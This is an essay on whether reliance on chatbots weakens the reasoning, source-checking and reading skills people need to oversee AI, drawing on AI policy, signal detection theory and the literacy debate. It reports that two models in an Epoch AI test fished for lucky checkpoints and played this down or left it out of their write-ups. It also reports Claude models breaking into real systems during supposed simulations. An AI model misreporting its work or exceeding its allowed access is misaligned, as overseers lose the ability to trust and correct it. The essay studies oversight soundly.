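# Conversational AI and the Reasoning, Source-Checking and Reading Skills That Human Oversight Needs

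## The worry and the argument behind it

Conversational AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is software that composes replies to questions people type or speak in ordinary language. More than a billion people use such systems every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They use them partly for things they would once have looked up in a document or written themselves. Some researchers and many essayists worry that people who work this way will lose skills they need to notice when an AI system has gone wrong.

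Two hypothetical officials must each decide whether to trust the same consultants' report. The first spends most of two days reading it, opening the papers in its footnotes and looking up a court judgment it quotes. The second gives the file to a chatbot and asks it to summarize the report and judge whether it is sound. A minute later he has a summary, a couple of reservations and a remark that the sourcing looks solid.

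In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte produced a 237-page study for the Australian government. The study cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A researcher noticed the fabrications (Fortune, 2025), and Deloitte admitted in a revised version that it had used generative AI.

The second official may do well. A chatbot with web search might find that the papers don't exist, and sooner than his colleague would. But if the chatbot is wrong, he can judge its answer only by how convincing it sounds, and the United Nations panel warns that users often take confident wording as a sign of reliable content. The longer-term worry is that after ten years of working this way, he may no longer be able to do what she did.

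### The terms

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system's work, judge it, and can correct, reject or stop it. A nurse who reads an AI-drafted discharge letter and strikes out a wrong dose is overseeing the system that wrote it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight in nearly the same way. According to the paper, the European Union's AI Act expects people to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or disregard them. The Act also expects people to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

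An overseer is anyone who does this work, including professionals, members of public bodies and the official with the chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the companies behind commercial chatbots tell users to check the answers, which leaves much of the oversight to those users.

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task takes. A driver who follows satellite navigation offloads the job of finding the way. People have always done this, often with very little harm. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, gives the calculator as its harmless case, but it describes the harm as limited or absent for adults who already know arithmetic. That description doesn't cover a child who gets a calculator before learning the multiplication tables.

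Three capacities matter for the argument below. Sustained reasoning is staying with a problem through several dependent steps without being given the answer. The first official does this when she works through a page of arithmetic to check whether the savings the consultants promise follow from their own figures. Source tracing is following a claim back to its source and judging that source, as when she opens the court judgment and finds that the quoted sentence isn't in it. Critical reading is understanding a text well enough to find what is wrong, missing or unsupported in it. She might notice that a report in favour of a new scheme omits the cost of the old one.

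These skills overlap, and they can be quite ordinary. Source tracing in particular can be mostly a matter of patience. In *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, George (2026) reports that the South African government withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. She also mentions a report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in which by one count 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect. Someone who checked five of those footnotes at random would have had a slightly less than one-in-four chance of finding an incorrect one.

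### How seriously experts take it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than a hundred independent experts, says that in some contexts people's reliance on AI for cognitive tasks "may negatively impact their critical thinking skills and memory" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It also acknowledges that offloading can free up mental resources and make people more efficient. It describes the research on AI use, offloading and critical thinking as "nascent" and calls for further studies to support the findings so far.

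Bengio and colleagues are much more cautious about oversight itself. They cite an argument from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, that people whose decision-making has degraded could become worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, which would slowly make institutions less accountable. Bengio and colleagues call this possibility, along with wider effects on society, "highly speculative", and add that researchers lack methods for detecting or measuring effects on that scale. They use the term "passive loss of control" for a possible end point, where people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control without any system having seized it.

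Five months later, the United Nations panel was no more confident. It said that evidence on human autonomy was still emerging and that how individual habits come to affect whole societies was poorly understood.

Other writers make stronger claims. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, hold that overseeing AI itself degrades the overseer. But the Safety Report's two different degrees of caution seem about right as a starting point, because it takes several more steps to get from the claim that relying on AI may weaken critical thinking to the claim that people will therefore oversee AI less well.

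### The argument

Written out, the steps are these:

1. Overseeing an AI system well depends on sustained reasoning, source tracing and critical reading.
2. People build these capacities, and keep them up, by reading and writing.
3. Conversation with AI is replacing reading and writing.
4. Conversation with AI does not exercise the capacities enough, so they weaken, and the weakening lasts.
5. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

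Therefore, human oversight of AI weakens.

The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives a shorter version of the argument, in which people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and the AI is now doing that practice instead. This may be right, but it doesn't specify which skills are at stake or where they come from. The longer version includes both, so it could be wrong in more ways.

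Premise 1 may look too obvious to doubt, but it needs testing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people oversee AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps largely by themselves), points out that somebody who delegates a task to an AI system still has to decide what to hand over, assess what comes back and know when to look harder. A user can go on prompting and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details, so overseers plainly need some mental skill beyond being present. They may not always need reasoning, source-checking and critical reading, though. For example, a person can test an AI-written spreadsheet formula on ten cases where she already knows the answer, which takes hardly any critical reading. If most oversight turned out to be like that, people could become worse readers and reasoners without becoming worse overseers. The loss might matter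 for other reasons, but not for the control of AI. Researchers could find out by studying people who are actually checking AI work and seeing what separates those who catch the errors from those who don't.

Premise 2 concerns where the capacities come from. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) argues that learning to follow an intricate argument and form judgments *is* learning to think, and that advanced societies have taught this for hundreds of years through close familiarity with human writing. Behind this is a much older and broader idea, the literacy thesis, which the scholar Walter Ong made famous in 1982. It holds that writing changed how people think as well as what they could record. But people may learn to reason at least as much from arguing with their relatives, repairing engines or sitting on juries. In that case, moving from the page to the chatbot would remove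 one kind of practice among many and do less damage. Historians, anthropologists and psychologists have gathered most of the evidence on this question, much of it long before chatbots existed.

Premise 3 is that conversation with AI is *replacing* reading and writing. This is a factual claim about how people spend their time, and the figure of a billion weekly users does not settle it. Those users might have given up reading reports, but they might instead have given up web searches, phone calls to a knowledgeable relative, or nothing at all. The claim is also conceptually difficult, because someone who types a question and reads a six-paragraph reply is writing and reading. Marz, in *The Return to Orality*, objects to talk of a return to a spoken culture for this reason: digital text, including chatbot text, is still writing. If premise 3 is false, oversight would be safe from this particular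 danger even if the other premises were true, because people would be getting their practice as before. Testing the premise requires usage records, time diaries and surveys, since a laboratory experiment can't help much.

Most of the public argument is about premise 4, which claims both that conversation with AI gives the capacities too little exercise and that the resulting weakness lasts. The psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, accept that offloading to AI can get in the way of acquiring a skill (never-skilling) and can let an existing one decay (deskilling). But they think the risk depends on how people use the AI, and they raise the possibility that basic cognitive abilities are more resilient than people fear. The journalist Rosen (2026), in *Is AI making us dumber?*, similarly distinguishes tools that replace a learner's effort from tools that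 guide it.

*Outsourcing thinking* (2026) summarises a different objection, from a post by the blogger Andy Masley. Masley attacks what he calls the lump of cognition fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so any thinking a machine does is lost to the person. The name plays on the economists' "lump of labour", the mistaken idea that there is only so much work to go round. On this view, the second official might use the two saved days to work on a harder question. A chatbot that makes frequent mistakes could even give its users regular practice in catching them, if they check its answers.

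But if people perform worse after relying on AI and recover after a few weeks of doing the work themselves, the first half of premise 4 would be true and the second half false. The decline would still be a problem for an overseer who needs the skill immediately, but an employer could fix it with a refresher course. To distinguish a temporary decline from a lasting one, experiments need to test people without the AI and then test them again much later. Bengio and colleagues list separating short-term adjustment from longer-lasting change among the main difficulties that policymakers face.

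Premise 5, that nothing else makes up for the loss, is easy to overlook. It is also hard to establish, because it requires ruling out every possible remedy. Pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, as the World Economic Forum article notes, and other professions could require similar practice. Publishers could verify citations automatically. A second AI system could check the first, or a few trained reviewers could do the close reading on everyone's behalf. If such measures work well enough, oversight could stay as strong as it was even if individuals lost much of their skill, much as banks still keep accurate accounts although most adults have grown slow at long division. The evidence would have to come from trials of the measures themselves. At present, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the measures were working because, as the United Nations panel observes, nobody has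 yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement.

So strong evidence for one premise does very little to support the others. A flawless experiment showing that chatbot users reason less well a year later would support premise 4 but leave open whether most people are reading less. Doubts about each premise also compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should give all five together only about a 33% chance.

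That 33% covers only one way oversight could weaken, so it is not the overall probability that oversight will weaken. Oversight could also weaken because AI systems become more capable. GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts with PhDs score roughly 65%. According to the World Economic Forum article, an early version of GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. An overseer who has lost no skill and reads as closely as ever may still find such a system much harder to judge than the one she was checking three years ago.

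## What overseeing an AI system demands of a person

Premise 1 is that good oversight depends on sustained reasoning, source tracing and critical reading. Lawmakers and researchers have tried to describe what an overseer needs, but neither name those three capacities. Broader words such as "understand" and "interpret" may cover them, or overseers may mostly need other things.

### What European law asks for

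Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as the circumstances require, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system safely.

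Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules this year. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. Rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028. The delay changes only the timing. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys noted that the original proposal did not change the content of Articles 9 to 15.

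Overriding or stopping a system mostly takes authority and a working control. Spotting anomalies and interpreting outputs take understanding, and how much depends on the output. An afternoon's training might be enough to interpret a score from one to ten, but interpreting a forty-page draft policy means reading it and its footnotes critically. Article 14 uses the same wording for both. It also doesn't cover most everyday use of conversational AI, since an official who asks a chatbot about a consultants' report is not normally using a high-risk system.

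### The four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They then ask what a person must have in order to reduce it, and arrive at four conditions. An overseer is effective if and only if she has:

- causal power, meaning she can actually change what the system does or what follows from it;
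- epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is coming and what would avert it;
- self-control, meaning she can decide on an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk.

An excellent reader may still lack other things that oversight requires. An overseer whose stop button is broken lacks causal power. Someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles lacks self-control in this sense if the job is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive. A racist who oversees a university admissions system lacks fitting intentions.

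Reasoning, source-checking and reading skills belong almost entirely under epistemic access, though sustained reasoning also depends on self-control, because an exhausted person can't follow a long argument. Many other things affect epistemic access. Of the sixteen factors that Sterz and colleagues say help or hinder oversight, they link fourteen to it, including how clearly the system displays its results, whether the overseer knows the field, and whether she has formed her own view before seeing the system's. Skill at reading or reasoning is not among the sixteen, although Sterz and colleagues mention "cognitive abilities" as something a longer discussion could cover.

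That omission doesn't refute premise 1. Sterz and colleagues give the example of doctors who notice a wrong diagnosis more quickly because they know the disease well, and some of what they call domain expertise is surely the ability to reason through a case. They also say that an overseer without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective. But their paper is conceptual, and they acknowledge that working out which factors affect which conditions will take a good deal of empirical research.

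Their scheme also makes it easier to see how oversight can fail even when the overseer is skilled enough. Suppose an overseer has to file a written justification every time she overrides the system. She spots a doubtful output, thinks about the form, and lets the output through. Teaching her to read more closely wouldn't help, but changing the job might. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the related suggestion that overseers are more likely to want to do their work well when it is more motivating and satisfying.

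### Lost skill and lost suspicion

An overseer who has the authority, the time and the motive can still pass faulty work, for two different reasons. Markus Langer, a psychologist who co-wrote the four conditions, and other colleagues argued in 2024 that detecting an AI system's errors is a signal detection task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes it the same way.

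Signal detection theory describes how people pick out something real against a noisy background, such as an aircraft on a radar screen. In AI oversight, the overseer forms some level of suspicion about each output, based on cues such as a footnote that leads nowhere or a total that doesn't add up. Sound outputs raise a little suspicion too, because true things sometimes look odd. On a graph of her suspicion, the sound outputs form one bell curve and the faulty outputs form a second, further to the right.

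Her sensitivity, *d*, is how well she can tell faulty work from sound work, measured as the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Her criterion, *c*, is how much suspicion it takes before she flags something, measured from the peak of the sound curve. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its peak, then she catches a share Φ(*d* − *c*) of the faults and wrongly flags a share Φ(−*c*) of the sound outputs.

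Suppose she sees 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. With a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 1, she catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the faults, which is about 42. She also wrongly flags Φ(−1), or 16%, of the 950 sound outputs, which is about 151. The table shows how these results change if her sensitivity or criterion changes.

| | Sensitivity | Criterion | Faults caught, of 50 | Sound outputs wrongly flagged, of 950 |
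|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 42 | 151 |
| After losing skill | 1 | 1 | 25 | 151 |
| After losing suspicion | 2 | 2 | 25 | 22 |

Either way, she now misses half the faults, so a manager who counted only the misses couldn't tell which had happened. A manager who looked only at her flags might wrongly conclude that she had improved, because the share of flagged outputs that are really faulty rises from about 22% to more than half when she becomes less suspicious.

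Excessive trust and lost skill need different remedies. An overseer who has become too trusting may need only a reminder of how common faults are, or a few planted faults to keep her alert. An overseer who has lost skill needs practice or better information. If the manager gave her only the reminder, she would still have a sensitivity of 1, and to get back to 42 catches she would have to lower her criterion to 0 and wrongly flag half of the sound outputs, 475 in all.

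A raised criterion isn't always a mistake, either, but it becomes a problem when nobody has thought about how bad a miss would be. With a sensitivity of 2 and these proportions, a criterion of 1 makes sense if a missed fault is 19 times as bad as a needless flag. If it is only about two and a half times as bad, the best criterion is roughly 2, and an overseer who catches 25 faults is doing what she should. Sterz and colleagues make a similar point about automation bias, arguing that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other things when a system is usually right.

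Premise 1 is about sensitivity, which can also fall because a skilled person doesn't look. *Keeping an Eye on AI* mentions lapses of attention and motivation, as well as poor training, among the reasons overseers fail to detect cues. A skilled reader who never opens the court judgment gets no cue from it. So an experiment that found lower sensitivity among chatbot users would still have to show that they couldn't find the faults when they tried.

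### Two real checks on AI work

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued in a report that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. The report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. One part covers misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, and the core argument of that part alone has eight numbered claims.

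Checking the third claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes sustained reasoning. The claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Of the four supporting arguments, two conclude "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, past experience with older models and the assessment of the new ones might both look reassuring for the same bad reason. To see that, a reader has to hold several sections in mind at once.

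METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published its review of this part in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Accepting a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it is an example of critical reading. A person who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed its objections to Anthropic's reasoning, which are more useful than the verdict.

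They also worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which ordinary readers did not have. It included examples left out of the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not have reached that view from the public version alone, however carefully they read it.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that neither came close, though this was not apparent from the models' write-ups.

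Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. In its working record, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods came from. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a reviewer who checked only for false statements might have missed these problems.

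The reviewers had to notice what was missing, trace supposedly new methods back to older ones, and reason about the numbers. On a generous assessment, Sol had achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the reviewers compared results at similar running times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. This one job required all three capacities, so it illustrates premise 1 well.

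It is still only an illustration, because everyone doing the checking was a specialist, and specialist knowledge may account for much of what looks like good reading. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study of two unpublished research projects, AI agents spent six days on questions that human researchers had already worked on. Those researchers then judged the agents' papers and rejected both. They knew the problems from their own work, and a more careful reader from another field might well have accepted the papers. None of these three exercises compared strong and weak readers with equal expertise, so they don't show how much the reading itself contributed.

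### Reviewers, users and the public

METR and Epoch AI did the kind of oversight that professionals do, with time set aside for it. Most people who oversee AI are users, and their position is nearly the reverse. A chatbot user has all the causal power he needs, because he can ignore the reply, but he may have no good way of telling whether he should.

He is also trying to get something done. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who use AI agents have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. They cite studies in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers had shortcuts of their own, such as assuming that code was correct once it passed its tests. (Professional supervisors suffer from fatigue and loss of skill as well.)

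A user can test a spreadsheet formula without reading it closely, but to tell whether a summary of a report is misleading, they have to go back to the report and be able to understand it.

The public oversees AI in a third way, through elections, legislatures, the press and what people buy, and it gets nearly all its information second-hand. In November 2026 METR published further work, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers could not check this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses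 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental than redaction. AI companies don't make structured safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, Cotra writes, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Even people with excellent reading skills would therefore still have to rely on METR's judgment.

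Critical reading would at least help people rely on the October review accurately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the review in a section heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026): "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Someone who remembers only half of this will be either alarmed by the first half or reassured by the second. Remembering both takes a modest amount of critical reading, of a kind a voter could plausibly use.

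Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed humans. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff the army, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions could drift away from what people want without anyone planning it, and people would have less and less leverage to correct them. These changes could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers could use their wealth to shape the rules.

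In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, that is chiefly a loss of causal power. Citizens might understand what was going wrong but be unable to stop it. Weaker reasoning and reading would make things worse indirectly, because people would notice the problem later, when they had less leverage. So even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, premise 1 plays only a supporting role in their argument.

### Output that nobody could read

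A blunter objection to premise 1 is that AI systems may produce so much, so quickly and by such obscure means that no human reader could oversee them. In that case, it hardly matters whether people's reading gets worse.

The objection is very strong as far as size is concerned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then widened the search to roughly 481 million. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to get through them. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which would still have taken the same reader more than 75 working years.

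Reading a random sample of outputs works for finding common faults. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a person who picks 50 at random has a better than 90% chance of including at least one faulty output. But if four incidents are scattered through 481 million transcripts, any sample a person could read would almost certainly miss them all.

But the first scan relied on an AI-driven search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained the fourth incident. People don't need to read millions of transcripts to ask whether a search covered everything it should have. With this much output, they need to read the description of the search critically, looking for what is missing, rather than the transcripts themselves.

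A system can act too fast for an overseer's skill to help. Sterz and colleagues, for example, imagine an override that is available for only a split second. Somebody has to slow such a system down or make it wait for approval.

Mitchell and colleagues note that it can be practically impossible to find out why an agent chose a particular tool, and that the reasoning an agent writes down may not reflect what drove its actions. Even a careful reader of that reasoning could be confident but wrong about why the agent acted. Epoch AI's reviewers fared better because the record included the remark about fishing for checkpoints. In some fields, the overseer can skip most of the reading. If a computer has checked a mathematical proof, for example, she only needs to make sure that it proves the right statement.

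The objection therefore defeats premise 1 as a claim about all oversight. It is much weaker where people judge written accounts of what AI systems have done, or where users depend on prose they can check only by reading it. It also suggests that a few hundred good reviewers might do more for the control of advanced AI than a general improvement in the public's reading, and their skills could hold up even if everyone else's declined. But a country where students never learned to work through a long argument would have trouble replacing those reviewers.

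## Whether writing changed how people reason

Premise 2 is that people build and maintain the three capacities by reading and writing. Behind it is the literacy thesis, the claim that writing changed how people think, which scholars have debated since the early 1960s.

The strong version of the thesis is that literacy causes abstract reasoning, so people who never learned to read can barely do it or can't do it at all. The weak version is that writing makes some reasoning easier, much as a pencil makes long multiplication easier.

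The worry about AI doesn't depend on the strong claim, since chatbot users still know how to read. But the weak claim may not be enough to support it. If writing helps only while the page is in front of a person, someone who switches to another tool loses only that help. Premise 2 holds only if practice with written text leaves people with lasting skills that they can apply to an AI system's work.

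### What writing is supposed to do

The best-known version of the thesis is *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), by the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt. The paper begins with how societies without writing remember their past. Everything such a society knows about its past is in somebody's memory and reaches the next generation through conversation. People tend to remember what still matters to them and forget the rest, so the society's account of its past keeps changing to suit the present.

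Goody gave an example from his fieldwork among the Gonja of northern Ghana. At the start of the twentieth century, their state had seven divisions whose chiefs could become its ruler, and the Gonja said that its founder had seven sons. Two of those divisions then disappeared, and sixty years after the first account, the Gonja said that the founder had five sons. The story could have changed without anyone lying, and people were unlikely to notice the change without a written copy of the old version.

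Writing preserves the old version of a story, so people can compare it with the new one and see that they conflict. Goody and Watt think this happened in Greece once the poems of Homer and Hesiod were written down. Within a century or two, Greek authors were complaining that the traditional stories didn't agree. One of them, Hecataeus, called the stories "many and in my opinion ridiculous" and wrote an account he believed, which later authors could criticise in turn. Goody and Watt accept that societies without writing have sceptics too, but think their doubts don't accumulate.

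They also tie formal logic to writing. They doubt that anyone could have composed an argument as long as Plato's *Republic* without writing, or fully understood it just by listening. Aristotle, who first set out rules for valid reasoning, used letters of the alphabet to stand for general terms.

In another of Goody and Watt's examples, being able to read did not make British officials good at source tracing. The Tiv of Nigeria recited genealogies going back some twelve generations and used them in court to argue about what one man owed another. British officials wrote the genealogies down so that later officials could consult them. Forty years later, the Tiv said the written lists were wrong, and the officials insisted they were right. According to Goody and Watt, neither side realized that the genealogies described how groups were related in the present, and so had to change when the groups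 did. The officials had a record that exposed a contradiction, but they drew the wrong conclusion because they never asked what it was a record of.

The classicist Eric Havelock argued in *Preface to Plato* (1963) that the early Greeks kept their customs and history in verse because people can remember verse. In his view, someone busy remembering a long poem and performing it with feeling could not easily stop to ask whether it was true. Once people could store this material in writing, they had attention to spare for criticism. Goody made much the same point in a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*. He argued that people no longer had to organise their intellectual lives around the problem of storage, and could stand back from a fixed text and examine it.

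In today's terms, Havelock was describing cognitive offloading, and he thought it did the Greeks good. Plato, who grew up when writing was already widespread, was less sure. In his dialogue *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns the god who invented writing that it will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Both could be right, since the Greeks may have lost some power of memory and gained some power of analysis. But they used writing to store information, while an official who asks a chatbot whether a report is sound hands over the judgment itself, so he won't necessarily benefit as Havelock thought the Greeks did.

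Walter Ong argues that writing mainly created distance between a claim and the person making it, which he calls separating the known from the knower. His 1986 paper, *Writing Is a Technology that Restructures Thought*, revisits ideas from his 1982 book *Orality and Literacy*. A listener hears a claim along with the speaker's tone of voice and whatever quarrel the two are having, while a reader can inspect a written claim apart from all that, as if it were an object. Ong thinks that writing also separates data from interpretation, and logic from persuasion.

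His account of orality, the habits of thought and expression in cultures that don't rely on writing, follows from the same idea. People who can't look anything up have to repeat what they know or lose it, so they favour proverbs, set phrases and stories over analysis, and can't devote much effort to speculation. He reserved the term "secondary orality" for radio and television, which depend on writing.

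Ong held something close to the strong claim. He wrote that wholly oral peoples, however wise, are "incapable of the protracted, intensive linear analysis" found in Plato's Socrates. But in the same essay he warned against attributing every change that follows writing to writing itself, which has social causes of its own. It is hard to hold both positions, because if writing arrives together with cities, property records and officials, the lack of long analysis in places without writing could have several explanations.

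The psychologist David Olson proposed the mechanism closest to what overseers do. When someone at dinner says "it's cold in here", the others work out that she wants the window shut and hardly notice her words. When the author is absent, a reader has mostly the words to go on and has to learn to ask what the words themselves mean. *What is Said and What is Meant in Speech and Writing* (1982) describes this as a reversal, in which the speaker's intention comes first in ordinary talk and the actual expressions come first in reading and writing.

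Olson concluded from this, in his 1977 essay *From Utterance to Text*, that literate people learn to work out what follows from a sentence taken by itself, whether or not it is true. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole summarise his view this way in *Literacy without Schooling* (1978). In *The World on Paper* (1994), Olson added that writing records words well but is poor at recording how the author meant readers to take them, for example as a firm assertion or a guess. He argued that readers had to develop their own ideas about how to take a text, and so learned to tell what it states from what somebody has read into it.

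Epoch AI's reviewers needed this skill to see what was wrong with the two models' write-ups. So if Olson's theory is right, it would strongly support premise 2. But his early experiments compared preschool children with schoolchildren and educated adults, and these groups differ in age and schooling as well as in whether they can read.

The historical evidence has a similar weakness, because so much of it comes from ancient Greece. The Greeks had an alphabet, but they also had rich cities and free citizens who took part in elections and lawmaking. Goody and Watt admit that they can't tell whether the alphabet caused the new ways of thinking or was only a necessary condition, and they doubt that anyone ever will. They also note that Egypt, Babylon and China had writing but didn't challenge tradition as thoroughly, perhaps because priests and administrators kept writing more to themselves.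 If so, much of the difference came from who was allowed to read and argue.

### The white bears

A more direct approach was to find living people who couldn't read and ask them to reason. Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist, did this in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932, on expeditions he planned with his colleague Lev Vygotsky. The Soviet state was opening village schools there and merging small farms into collective ones, so people who had taken part in these changes lived near people who hadn't.

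Luria describes the method in *Cultural Differences in Thinking*, a chapter of his memoirs. The researchers sat with villagers in tea houses or around campfires, talked for a long time, and slipped in their tasks as though they were riddles. When someone gave an answer, they asked how he had reached it and told him that another man had answered differently. An assistant took notes nearby, trying not to attract attention.

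Some of the riddles were syllogisms, arguments in which two statements together force a conclusion. In the best-known one, people heard that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. They then had to say what colour the bears in Novaya Zemlya are.

A 37-year-old villager said that there were different sorts of bears, that he had seen a black one, and that each place had its own animals. When the researchers repeated the problem, he replied, "We always speak only of what we see". He added that an old man who had seen a white bear might be worth believing, but that he himself had not seen one and could not say. A young Uzbek who was listening then said that, going by the words, the bears must be white.

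Many of the villagers who couldn't read answered this way. They did better with familiar subjects, such as whether cotton would grow in cold, damp England, but even then some answered only after a long discussion. People with some education drew the conclusion at once.

Luria found the same pattern when he asked which things belonged together. He showed Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet. Rakmat refused to leave out the log, because he said the tools would be useless without wood. When Luria's team told him that another man had grouped the three tools, he supposed that the man had plenty of firewood.

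Luria concluded that new ways of working, and above all schooling, had changed the structure of people's thinking within a few years. His results are striking, but they are poor evidence about writing itself because his five groups, as he describes them, differed in several ways at once.

| Group | Schooling | Reading and writing | Way of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in remote villages | None | None | Kept apart from modern social life |
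| Peasants in remote villages | None described | None | Farmed for themselves |
| Women training to teach kindergarten | Usually none before a short course | Almost no training | Taking part in the new society |
| Collective farm workers | Brief | Many barely literate | Planned work, shared out labour, tracked output |
| Women at a teachers' school | Two or three years | Some, still limited | Preparing for a profession |

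Every group that could read well had also gone to school or taken up a new kind of life. A collective farm worker who reasoned from the premises might have learned to do so in a classroom, or at meetings where he had to defend a production plan for fields he had never seen. Luria expected even the kindergarten trainees, who had hardly any literacy training, to show the change in reasoning. He was testing a theory about society as a whole and did not set out to isolate the effect of literacy.

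Politics also complicates the results. In his *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's book, Cole (1976) writes that Luria went partly to find evidence of the intellectual benefits of the socialist order. Soviet critics attacked him anyway, because his data could look like an insult to the peasants, and the book didn't appear in Russian until 1974.

Cole also suspects that the peasants already had the modes of thought that Luria believed they had acquired, and learned to apply them to the unusual task of answering a psychologist's questions. The transcripts partly support this. The villager asked about bears had a good rule about testimony, which was to trust people who had been there. Rakmat agreed that no single word covered both wheels and pliers, but didn't think that mattered.

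Other results fit Cole's reading less well. Luria had people repeat each syllogism before answering it, and several couldn't do so accurately. One turned a syllogism about gold and precious metals into two unrelated questions, and another recalled it as saying that precious metals do rust. These mistakes don't look like polite refusals to take part, but they may show only that the form was unfamiliar, since most people garble a kind of speech they have never heard.

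Before believing a report, an overseer should ask, as the villager did, who has seen what it describes. She also needs the young Uzbek's ability to accept premises for the sake of argument and check whether the conclusion follows. Luria's evidence suggests that people learn this second habit, but it doesn't establish whether they learn it from writing.

According to *A reproduction of Luria's expedition*, Luria's colleagues often urged him to repeat the study forty years later, but he thought education had changed the region too much for a repeat to make sense.

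### A script learned outside school

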